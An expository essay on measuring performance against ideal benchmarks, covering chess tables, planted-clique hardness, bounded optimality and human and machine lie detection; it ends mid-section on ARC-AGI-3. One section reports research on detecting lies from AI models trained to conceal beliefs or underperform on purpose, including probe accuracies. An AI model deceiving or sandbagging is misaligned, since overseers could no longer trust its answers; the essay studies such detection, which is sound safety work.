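Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007 and proved that the game is a draw if neither side errs. Chess is unsolved, but programmers have built tables of the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, apart from some technicalities such as castling. They built the tables by starting from the checkmates and working backwards. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent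 in a won one. All remaining positions are draws.

These tables showed that experts were further from perfect than they thought. Chess books had treated two bishops against a knight as generally drawn, until Ken Thompson's calculations in the 1980s showed that the bishops usually win, in up to 66 moves. In the late 1970s, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook, with a computer playing the rook's side from such a table. Perfect play would have won within 31 moves. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow, studied the ending, and then succeeded on the 50th move.

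Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used the tables to score a very large number of human moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it changed the result under perfect play, such as from a win to a draw. A position's difficulty, measured by the share of available moves that are blunders, predicted errors better than the player's skill or remaining time did.

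Perfect play is the best possible performance only against a perfect opponent. In a drawn position, the table rates all drawing moves as equal, but one of them may set a trap that most people fall into. A program that models how people err could win more games against them than one that picks any correct move from the table. To calculate the best possible performance against people, the ideal observer would also need a generative model of its opponents.

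Language models can show a purely computational gap on much easier problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on four kinds of task: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding the number at a given place in a list. The prompt contained everything needed, so an ideal observer would score 100%. The models reasoned step by step, but their chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer.

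When adding numbers, the models' success rate decayed over a length of about 26 numbers for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 364 for the largest (70 billion). If success starts at 100% and decays towards zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. Each doubling of model size multiplied the decay length by about 1.6. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and any model that can run code could add the numbers exactly. The gap in addition comes from how the models carry out a simple method, whereas nobody knows a simple method for playing chess optimally.

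### A hidden group of friends

In some tasks the evidence is overwhelming, but no known method can find it quickly. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group called a clique. Checking a proposed clique is easy, but no known way to find one is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

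The planted clique problem turns this into a detection task with a known generative model. The experimenter tosses a coin for each pair of n people to decide whether they are friends. On half the trials, the experimenter also chooses k people at random and makes them all friends with each other. The observer sees every friendship and must say whether the network contains a planted clique.

The ideal observer compares how probable the network is with and without a planted clique. If a particular group of k people is the planted one, all k(k − 1)/2 of its friendships are certain, whereas by chance each has a probability of one half. Averaging over all the groups that could be the planted one gives a likelihood ratio of

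(number of cliques of size k in the network) / (number expected by chance)

so the ideal observer only has to count cliques. Among a million people, the number of 300-person cliques expected by chance is about 1 in 10^12,000. A single one is practically proof of planting, and the ideal observer makes almost no errors. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, put the smallest size at which exhaustive search works at just above 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 here. But trying every group of 40 would mean checking about 10^192 groups.

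A fast method has to look for indirect signs, such as a person's number of friends. Each person has about 500,000 friends, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to a 300-person clique adds about 150 more. That is 0.3 standard deviations, the same signal strength as one pixel of the faint square. But the observer doesn't know which 300 people to add up, whereas the ideal observer of the square knows which 100 pixels to use.

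Guruswami and Wang (2025) explain that when k is well above √(n log n), the clique's members have the most friends. With a million people, that takes a clique of several thousand. Spectral methods, which look for the main patterns in the whole table of friendships, work down to about √n, or 1,000 people. The best nearly linear method (one whose running time grows little faster than the number of pairs) works down to about 607. It repeatedly updates an estimate of how likely each person is to be a member, using the estimates for everyone else.

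To find smaller cliques, a program can guess a few members and keep only the people who are friends with all of them. If it guesses two members correctly, the pool shrinks from a million people to about 250,000 and still contains the rest of the clique. The nearly linear method can then find cliques of about 304 people, rather than 607. But a random guess of two people is right only about once in ten million tries. Kunisky and Mao found faster ways to look for such cliques, partly by using fast matrix multiplication. The table uses their formulas to estimate running times for a million people on a computer that performs a trillion steps per second. The estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

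| Clique size | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | n² | 1 second |
| 332 | n^2.37 | 3 minutes |
| 152 | n^3.25 | 1 year |
| 76 | n^4.20 | 500,000 years |

A faster way to multiply matrices that OpenAI published in October 2026 reduces the three minutes to about half a minute. In every row of this table, the network contains enough evidence that the ideal observer would hardly ever err, but the size of clique that a real machine can find depends on how long it can run.

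An efficiency score would not show how much of the gap is due to limited computing power. An ideal observer could find a clique of 607 using only about 5% of the people, chosen at random, and so about 0.3% of the pairs. If each pair counts as a sample, the nearly linear method has an efficiency of about 0.003 at that size, even though nobody knows of a better method that runs as fast.

### Hardness is often a conjecture

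The planted clique conjecture holds that no efficient method can find cliques much smaller than √n. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) designed an encryption scheme whose security depends partly on a version of this conjecture.

Part of the evidence that the planted clique problem has no efficient solution is that researchers have looked for one since the 1990s and failed. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* also lists several classes of methods that have been proved to fail, including statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of increasingly powerful optimisation methods. Neither the failed attempts nor these proofs rule out a new type of method. A proof that no efficient solution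 exists would also settle P versus NP, because if every problem with easily checked answers had an efficient solution, so would this one. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open.

Recent events show how such beliefs can fail. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes/no variables meets a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis said that solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that beats every such bound. An internal Claude model discovered it, and a computer-checkable proof accompanies it. According to Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's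 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes about

2^(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out constant factors in the exponent and a smaller factor for the length of the formula. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly.

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that several other central hypotheses were disproved within weeks, each by an algebraic algorithm. One concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero, and another concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a post drafted two years earlier, which says the main reason for believing both was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. The post adds that this "is not mathematical evidence".

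Nobody seems to have announced a refutation of the planted clique conjecture as of early December 2026. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not threaten it directly. A planted clique can already be found in about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than exponential, so a method slightly faster than exponential does not help. The hyperclique result speeds up searches for groups of a fixed size, whereas the size of a planted clique grows with the network.

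Still, the other refutations justify somewhat less confidence. Proofs that classes of methods fail are stronger evidence than a record of failed attempts, but they can leave out algebraic methods. For example, statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently recover a hidden rule from noiseless parity equations, but Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, does so easily. However, a network made from coin tosses has no obvious algebraic structure to exploit.

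Some hardness results also need only a small correction. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of them still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method solves satisfiability in 2^(L^c) steps, where L is the length of the formula and c is any fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis.

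Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm and others like it are too slow to use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) proves, under a simplified count of the steps, that a broad class of algorithms including Anthropic's gains nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the standard practical method. The best performance a real machine can achieve on problems of realistic size has therefore hardly changed. We would also learn little about that limit from a theorem proving that very large problems are hard.

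### The best program for a given machine

One way to account for limited computing power is to lower the benchmark to what a particular machine could achieve. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a program as bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would score higher on average in the same environment. Such a program may make worse decisions than the standard ideal observer because it has limited time to compute them.

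Suppose a machine has to classify one scan per second, and guessing is right half the time. An ideal observer would be right on 99% of scans. A quick program takes one second per scan and is right on 80%. A thorough program is right on 95% of the scans it examines, but it takes three seconds per scan, so it must guess on two out of three and is right on only 65% overall. If these are the best two programs available and the machine can run only one of them, the quick one is bounded-optimal, but the thorough one would be on a machine three times as fast.

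Suppose a product running on the slower machine is right on 72% of scans. Its headroom is 27 percentage points. Better software alone could recover 8 of these, and the other 19 are due to the machine.

The bounded optimum is often harder to calculate than the ideal observer's score, because it requires comparing every program the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. The same factor must suffice however difficult the problems become.

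Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers explain behaviour as the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the mental effort it takes. Suppose people estimate probabilities by imagining a few possible answers, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and then choose the majority answer. At a meter reading of 11, each imagined answer has a 73% chance of being "low". The table shows the accuracy of this method before and after subtracting a penalty for each imagined answer.

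| Answers imagined | Correct | After a cost of 3 points each | After a cost of 1 point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 60.6% | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| No limit | 73.0% | – | – |

Someone who imagines a single answer behaves exactly like a probability matcher. They fall short of the standard ideal observer, but if they lose 3 points for each answer they imagine, they do as well as anyone could with this strategy. Vul, Goodman and colleagues made this argument in *One and Done?* (2014), showing that deciding after imagining very few answers can be the best policy when each one takes time.

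### Information that a limited observer can use

Bounded optimality limits the program but leaves the measure of evidence unchanged. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the measure itself. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The usable information that X carries about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best average surprisal that this family can achieve:

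usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here each H_V is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can achieve, first without X and then with it. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four switch combinations are equally common. The switches determine the lamp's state, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. A linear classifier can only add up a weight for each switch, so it can do no better than give each state a probability of 50%. The usable information for linear classifiers is therefore zero. It rises to 1 bit if someone adds a third input showing whether the switches differ.

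Processing can therefore create usable information, which is why cleaning up the data can help a limited classifier. A model's efficiency score also changes when it is measured against usable information instead of total information. If an image carries 1 bit about a diagnosis, the allowed family of predictors can use 0.4 bits, and a model extracts 0.3, the model has 30% of the total but 75% of what it could use. The 75% is too high if the family contains a better predictor than the one used to estimate the 0.4 bits, and training does not guarantee finding the best one.

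Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the running time instead and divide what a limited observer meets into two parts. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average surprisal of the data

with both measured in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as random.

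For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a million bits that look like coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed and predict the rest, so the true entropy is at most 128 bits. If the generator is secure, an observer with limited time can barely do better than guessing each bit, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The epiplexity is small because such an observer can learn almost no structure from the output.

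For prediction tasks, the time-bounded entropy could replace the true entropy as the benchmark. A model that guesses every bit would then count as nearly perfect instead of nearly useless. Epiplexity measures how much a dataset could teach, which may help in choosing training data, but it is not a ceiling on performance. The security of the generator is an unproven assumption, like the planted clique conjecture, so a faster method could change both numbers.

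### Choosing the limits in advance

Critics object that with enough added limits, any behaviour looks optimal. In the table of imagined answers, the person who imagines one answer is optimal if the penalty is 3 points per answer, but careless if it is 1 point, because imagining five would then be better. A researcher who sets the penalty after seeing the behaviour can reach either conclusion. Rahnev and Denison make a similar complaint, that almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of assumptions. In the extreme case, a benchmark limited to one network with its existing weights leaves only one program to choose from, and that program is optimal by definition.

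A theory that explains errors by limited computing power can be tested only if researchers specify the limits and measure them before they look at performance. Suppose separate tests show that the effort of imagining one answer is equivalent to losing 3 points, and the experimenter then doubles the reward for being right. Relative to the reward, the effort is now equivalent to losing 1.5 points, and imagining three answers becomes the best choice. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy will rise from about 61% to 65%. If it stays at 61%, either the theory or the measurement of effort is wrong.

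Such limits are easier to measure in machines than in people. An experimenter can set an AI model's running time, memory and number of output tokens, then repeat the test with ten times as much of each. If the score rises while the evidence stays the same, at least the part of the gap that closed was computational. If the score doesn't rise, the cause could still be computational, because the model may not be able to use the extra resources. Laber and colleagues' smaller models had room to write out their working but still failed at long sums that a pocket calculator could do.

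## Can an ideal lie detector be defined?

Researchers can define an ideal lie detector exactly only when they know the probabilities of the lies and truths it will judge, which so far has meant simple games. For ordinary statements, they can measure how well people and programs do, which gives a lower bound on the ideal detector's score. Unlike a planted clique, which leaves overwhelming evidence that takes too long to find, a lie may leave so little evidence that no amount of computing would help.

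### The best possible score

An ideal lie detector is an ideal observer for a task with two states, lie and truth. Its generative model specifies how often statements are lies, and how likely each possible piece of evidence is when a statement is a lie and when it is true. The evidence might be a transcript, a video or a record of activity inside an AI model, and the best possible performance depends on which kind is used.

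Suppose lies and truths are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For each piece of evidence x, the ideal detector picks the state that makes x more probable, so its share of correct answers is

best accuracy = ½ Σₓ max(P(x | lie), P(x | truth))

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the formula becomes

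best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

TV = ½ Σₓ |P(x | lie) − P(x | truth)|

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no piece of evidence occurs with both lies and truths.

Suppose the only evidence is how many checkable details a statement contains:

| Checkable details | Share of truths | Share of lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
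| Some | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Many | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so TV is 25% and the best accuracy is 62.5%. The ideal detector labels a statement a lie unless it has many details. It catches 75% of the liars and wrongly flags 50% of the truth-tellers. This 25-point gap equals TV, and no other rule can produce a larger one.

If lies and truths produce the same distribution of evidence, every rule accuses liars and truth-tellers at the same rate, so no judge or computer can exceed 50% accuracy. If the evidence can be reduced to a single Gaussian score with the same spread for lies and truths, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), the same formula as for the lamp.

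The share of lies matters too. If only 10% of statements in this example were lies, even a statement with few details would be true 82% of the time. A detector that weighted both mistakes equally would therefore classify every statement as true and be right 90% of the time.

### What people achieve

People without special aids or training are only slightly better than chance at judging whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. On average, people correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, or 54% of statements overall. Most of the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, so chance was 50%.

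The imbalance arises because people tend to believe what they hear, but this bias lowers their accuracy very little in such experiments. Bond and DePaulo calculated an average d′ of 0.24, at which an unbiased judge would be right 54.8% of the time. People in the same experiments averaged 54.5%. Their accuracy was low mainly because they could hardly tell lies from truths.

After Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance, average accuracy varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. But people did do better when they could hear the speaker. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both.

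*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations for people's poor accuracy at detecting lies. Either they rely on the wrong cues, or liars and truth-tellers behave too similarly for any cue to help much. A human score of 54% could reflect low efficiency, meaning that people score well below the ideal detector, or a low ceiling on what even the ideal detector could score.

In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) examined how well cues can predict lying. They cite an earlier review of 158 possible signs of lying, most of which were unrelated to lying, while the rest were generally weak. They then combined 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from at least two cues, such as what people said, their voice or their visible behaviour.

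The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.52 with actual lying, but that figure is too high because researchers had fitted each formula to the same statements it was predicting. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.93 and an accuracy of about 68%.

If the statements were comparable to those in Bond and DePaulo's review, people's efficiency would be at most (0.24/0.93)², or about 0.07, and it would be lower if a better formula exists. The comparison isn't quite fair to people, because the formulas came from statements that researchers had already labelled as true or false, and a person meeting a stranger has no such examples.

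*Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues* compared people and programs on the same 62 interview transcripts, 30 of them deceptive. Untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. A program that used features from two psychological theories reached 69.4%, and one that extracted its own features from the language reached 77.3%. The two programs' scores differ by about five transcripts, and with a sample this small, the better program's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 86%. Still, the transcripts seem to contain more evidence than the human judges used.

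### Ten weak cues

A simple calculation shows how a judge could score 54% when much better performance is possible. Suppose a statement offers ten independent cues, each with a d′ of 0.2. One cue alone gives an accuracy of 54%. An ideal detector adds up all ten, and since independent cues combine like the pixels of the faint square, its d′ is

0.2 × √10 = 0.63

This gives an accuracy of 62%. A judge who is right 54% of the time has a d′ of about 0.2 and an efficiency of (0.2/0.63)², or about 0.10, so the judge does as well as an ideal detector given only one of the ten cues.

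The judge might be using only one cue, but other mistakes produce similar scores. Someone who gave all ten cues equal weight but read three of them backwards, such as treating a sign of honesty as a sign of lying, would be right 55% of the time. Teaching that person to read those three correctly could raise their accuracy to 62%, but no teaching could raise it further.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cues are independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.3, the ten together would give a d′ of only 0.33 and an accuracy of 57%, and the same judge's efficiency would be 0.37 instead of 0.10. Real cues seem to overlap. In Hartwig and Bond's data, the strongest single cue had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, not far below the 0.52 for all the cues together, and formulas with more cues were no more accurate. To measure people's efficiency, researchers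 would need to know how the cues are correlated with each other as well as how strong each one is.

### When liars adapt

The total variation bound treats the distribution of lies as fixed. But unlike the noise in an image, which doesn't change when an observer learns to see through it, lies can change when liars expect scrutiny. If lies become more like truths, the total variation distance shrinks, which lowers the maximum accuracy any detector can reach, including the ideal one.

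Against liars who care only about avoiding detection, the ceiling is

lowest value of ½ (1 + TV) over all the kinds of lie available

The evidence available to a lie detector depends on what the liar knows and which facts other people can check. If liars could perfectly match the distribution of true statements, even an ideal detector would be at most 50% accurate. But most liars want to gain something, and the lie that would gain them the most may be less believable than a modest one. The liar's best strategy then depends on the detector's, and vice versa, which makes lie detection a game in the game theory sense.

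*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) presents a model of this game and tests it with marbles. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and tells a receiver how many are red. The receiver, who knows the mix in the box but not the draw, accepts the report or challenges it. In one version, an accepted report gives the sender a point for each red marble reported and the receiver a point for each blue one. A sender caught lying loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. A receiver who challenges a true report gets 5 points fewer than if they had accepted it.

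The receiver's expected value from challenging a report r is proportional to

Σₖ U(challenge; r, k) · P(r | k) · P(k)

where k is the true number of red marbles and U is the number of points at stake. P(k) comes from the mix in the box. P(r | k) is the probability that the sender reports r after drawing k, so it depends on how the sender lies. The sender, in turn, picks a report by estimating how likely the receiver is to challenge it.

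Suppose the sender reports seven red marbles and the receiver wants to win by as many points as possible, the goal Oey and colleagues set. Accepting the report leaves the receiver 4 points behind for that round. A correct challenge puts them 10 ahead, and a false accusation leaves them 9 behind. The receiver should therefore challenge if the probability of a lie is above 5/19, or about 26%. An honest sender would draw exactly seven red marbles about 12% of the time from a box that is half red, but less than 0.1% of the time from a box that is 20% red. The receiver should therefore be much more suspicious of the same report with the second box, and a sensible sender would expect this.

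This reasoning can continue indefinitely, because each side's best reply changes the other's. Oey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players reason to different depths. Some receivers challenge at random, others expect senders to assume random challenges, and so on. Each player responds to a weighted mix of these types.

In the first experiment, 212 students alternated between sender and receiver for 100 rounds against a computer program that they thought was another person. Students lied more often when the truth would have earned them fewer points. They also adjusted the size of their lies to the mix in the box, and as receivers they adjusted their suspicion to the mix and to what the sender stood to gain. Three simpler accounts of lying predict that the mix would not affect lies. In two of them, people who lie add a small amount to the truth, and in the third, senders assume that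 receivers challenge at random.

People might still have been choosing lies that they themselves found plausible. In a second experiment, some receivers had false beliefs about the box, and senders knew it. The senders fitted their lies to what the receiver believed, which is strong evidence that they were reasoning about the receiver's mind.

Oey and colleagues call their approach an ideal observer model, but it doesn't set an upper limit on performance. Its players favour better options but don't always choose the best one, and researchers usually tune the assumed depths of reasoning to match human behaviour. Researchers can still calculate an upper limit for the game. The experimenter knows the probability of every draw, so once the sender's strategy is known or measured, Bayes' rule gives the receiver's best reply to every report. If the sender changes strategy, researchers have to recalculate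 the limit.

### AI as a judge of human lies

General-purpose language models have done about as well as people, or worse, at judging whether people are lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. In another of the studies, described by Higley (2025) in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model judged most people to be lying, so it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.21, slightly below the human average of 0.24.

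A bad criterion causes a great many errors when most people are honest. On a set of interviews where people are right over 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) found that access to theories of deception did not improve language models' accuracy in judging whether statements were lies. A good theory might help a model identify which evidence is more common in lies, so they let four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, look up passages from the literature on seven theories before judging each statement. The 700 statements came from five published datasets. Over 39,200 judgments, accuracy was 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without.

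The theories changed the models' criteria, or how readily they judged a statement to be a lie, but didn't help them identify which statements were lies. Models that consulted the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details others could check, judged only 32% of statements to be true. With truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and expect honesty from others, the figure was 88%. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones might do better.

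Programs trained specifically on labelled lies and truths have scored higher. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on detecting human lies from text. Across 3,653 trained or prompted models, accuracy averaged 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, scored about one percentage point lower than simple statistical classifiers. Smaller language models further trained for the task scored 3.5 points higher than those classifiers.

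The 70–75% that Loconte and colleagues see as a ceiling is an average over many programs and datasets that researchers have tried, so it doesn't limit what the best program could do with any one dataset. They see a ceiling there partly because methods in which people score statements by hand reach similar figures. Hartwig and Bond's 68% isn't a limit either, because it also describes only methods that researchers have tried, although Loconte and colleagues write that combined cues can theoretically achieve "up to" that figure.

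Bad labels could also produce a plateau. Suppose a program is right about 80% of statements, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy would be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Only about an eighth of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth researchers could fully check. In about a quarter, researchers inferred the labels from sources such as a court's decision or human raters' impressions.

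Other flaws make programs look better than they are. A quarter of all the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the real reviews came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program can score well on it by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Programs lost 4.7 points on average when researchers tested them on a different dataset, and earlier studies found that accuracy could fall to chance on a new topic. Because there are errors in both directions, 74.4% is not a reliable upper or lower bound for lies in general.

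In an experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Monaro, 2026), letting people overrule a program's predictions either worsened its performance or didn't improve it. People overruled the program more often when its predictions were more confident, especially when it predicted a lie.

### Detecting lies told by AI

Researchers can record an AI model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces an answer, which gives them a kind of evidence they don't have for human liars. An ideal detector with both the activations and the text would do at least as well as one with only the text, but a real detector might do worse because it has to learn from examples.

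In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared both kinds of detector at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might be repeating a learned response without any belief about the sky. It would not be lying in either case, so a detector would be right not to flag it.

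The first tests used lies that models told because a prompt had asked for or encouraged them. The questions were trivia that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors did better on these lies with more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex or a habit of doing badly on maths questions in English. The table gives balanced accuracy for the median model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

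| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to 50 follow-up questions | 85% | 50% |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers whether it lied | 81% | 65% |

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The unrelated-questions detector falls between the two kinds because it uses the model's exact probabilities but not its activations.

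A detector that used only text did best on the trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. It was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's written reasoning as well as its answer. But this result is partly due to how the models were trained. Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples in which the written reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, so the trained models tended to state that belief in their reasoning.

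The probes' low scores are due partly to their criteria. Cooney and colleagues set each criterion so that the detector would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and the Apollo probe's criterion was badly placed for this task. The Apollo probe and the Did-You-Lie probe both had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies. If the scores for lies and honest answers were Gaussian with equal spread, that would mean a d′ of about 0.95, enough for a balanced accuracy of about 68% with the best criterion. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 52% therefore understates how well it separated lies from honest answers.

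To find out why detection got worse, they also prompted untrained models to hide the user's sex. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions performed close to chance even on these models, so they seem unable to detect this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85%, which suggests that training caused its later drop in performance.

Small choices of method can greatly change the headline result. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier test of the Apollo probe and found an error in how the original code set the criterion. In the original result, the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After the correction, it caught 73%.

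### Are these the right lies?

A ceiling calculated from laboratory lies applies elsewhere only if other lies produce the same evidence. In a typical experiment, the researcher randomly chooses who will lie, so liars and truth-tellers are otherwise alike. Outside the laboratory, people choose when to lie, and may do it mostly when they expect to succeed. Most of the research that Loconte and colleagues reviewed also concerned wholly invented statements, whereas everyday lies are often false details in a mostly true account.

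Hartwig and Bond found no sign that laboratory lies are too trivial to study, or that fear and guilt give away people with more to lose, as critics have argued. Cues correlated with lying at 0.55 for highly motivated people, most of whom were covering up a crime, and at 0.54 for people with no special motivation. Strong emotion made no significant difference either. Hartwig and Bond suggest that an honest suspect under pressure may behave much like a guilty one. Bond and DePaulo's results partly fit this explanation, since motivated people seemed less honest to judges whether or not they were lying. However, in experiments that varied motivation directly, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when people were motivated.

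This is reasonable evidence that laboratory results are not just a product of low stakes. But only 16 of the 144 samples involved highly motivated people, and in criminal investigations it is often hard to establish who lied. Similar average accuracy also doesn't mean that the cues are the same. Two sets of lies can differ from truthful statements by the same amount but in different ways, so a detector built for one could fail on the other.

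For AI, prompted lies are even less reliable evidence, because a model told to play a role might temporarily adopt the false belief. The trained models are closer to the case that matters most, a capable model that has learned to conceal its aims. Cooney and colleagues checked that some of the hidden beliefs affected behaviour in new situations. For example, they asked models with a hidden belief about the user's sex to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on it. The models trained from Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78% of such tests, and those from the older Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%.

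Even so, the researchers had taught these models to lie by imitating prompted behaviour, and lies that emerge in some other way during training could look different inside a model. The checks also require researchers to show what a model believes before they can show that it is lying. Showing what it believes is itself a form of lie detection, so however much data they collect, their tests can include only lies that some method can already expose. A detector may be more accurate on those than on lies that no method can expose.

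None of the models adapted to the detectors either. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them, which would make the test a game like the one with marbles. A detector's score would then depend on how good the other team was, and could fall if that team improved.

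## What would optimal baselines add to capability evaluations?

A lie detector that is right 74% of the time may be nearly as good as possible or far from it, and the same uncertainty applies to most tests of AI capabilities. Evaluators usually report the share of questions a model gets right, sometimes beside a human score. If they also knew the best possible score, they could tell how much a better model could improve on the current one's score.

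### Three yardsticks

Suppose a model scores 80% on three tests, each with two possible answers per question. The efficiencies assume Gaussian evidence, as with the lamp.

| Test | Model | People | Optimum | Model's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 80% | 1.00 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 99% | 0.13 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 92% | 0.36 |

The three tests look the same if we only compare percent correct. The human baseline shows that the model does worse than people on test C, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. Only the optimum shows that no model could do better on test A, and that 19 of every 20 errors the model makes on test B are avoidable.

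Wrong labels can lower the highest possible score too. If 20% of the labels in a two-choice test are wrong at random, a model that always gives the true answer scores 80%. If noisy evidence limits the best guesser to 90%, and 10% of the labels are also wrong, the highest expected score is 82%, by the same arithmetic as for the lie-detection programs. A model that reliably scores above that has probably seen the labels before.

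A perfect score may mean only that the test has no questions hard enough for the model to get wrong. Two models that both score 100% could differ greatly on harder questions.

An optimal baseline doesn't show whether the task matters, or whether any real machine could do the optimal calculation in time. A model with an efficiency of 0.1 may still be better than every person and good enough for the job.

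### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games, which are played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and within eight months AI had reached a perfect score.

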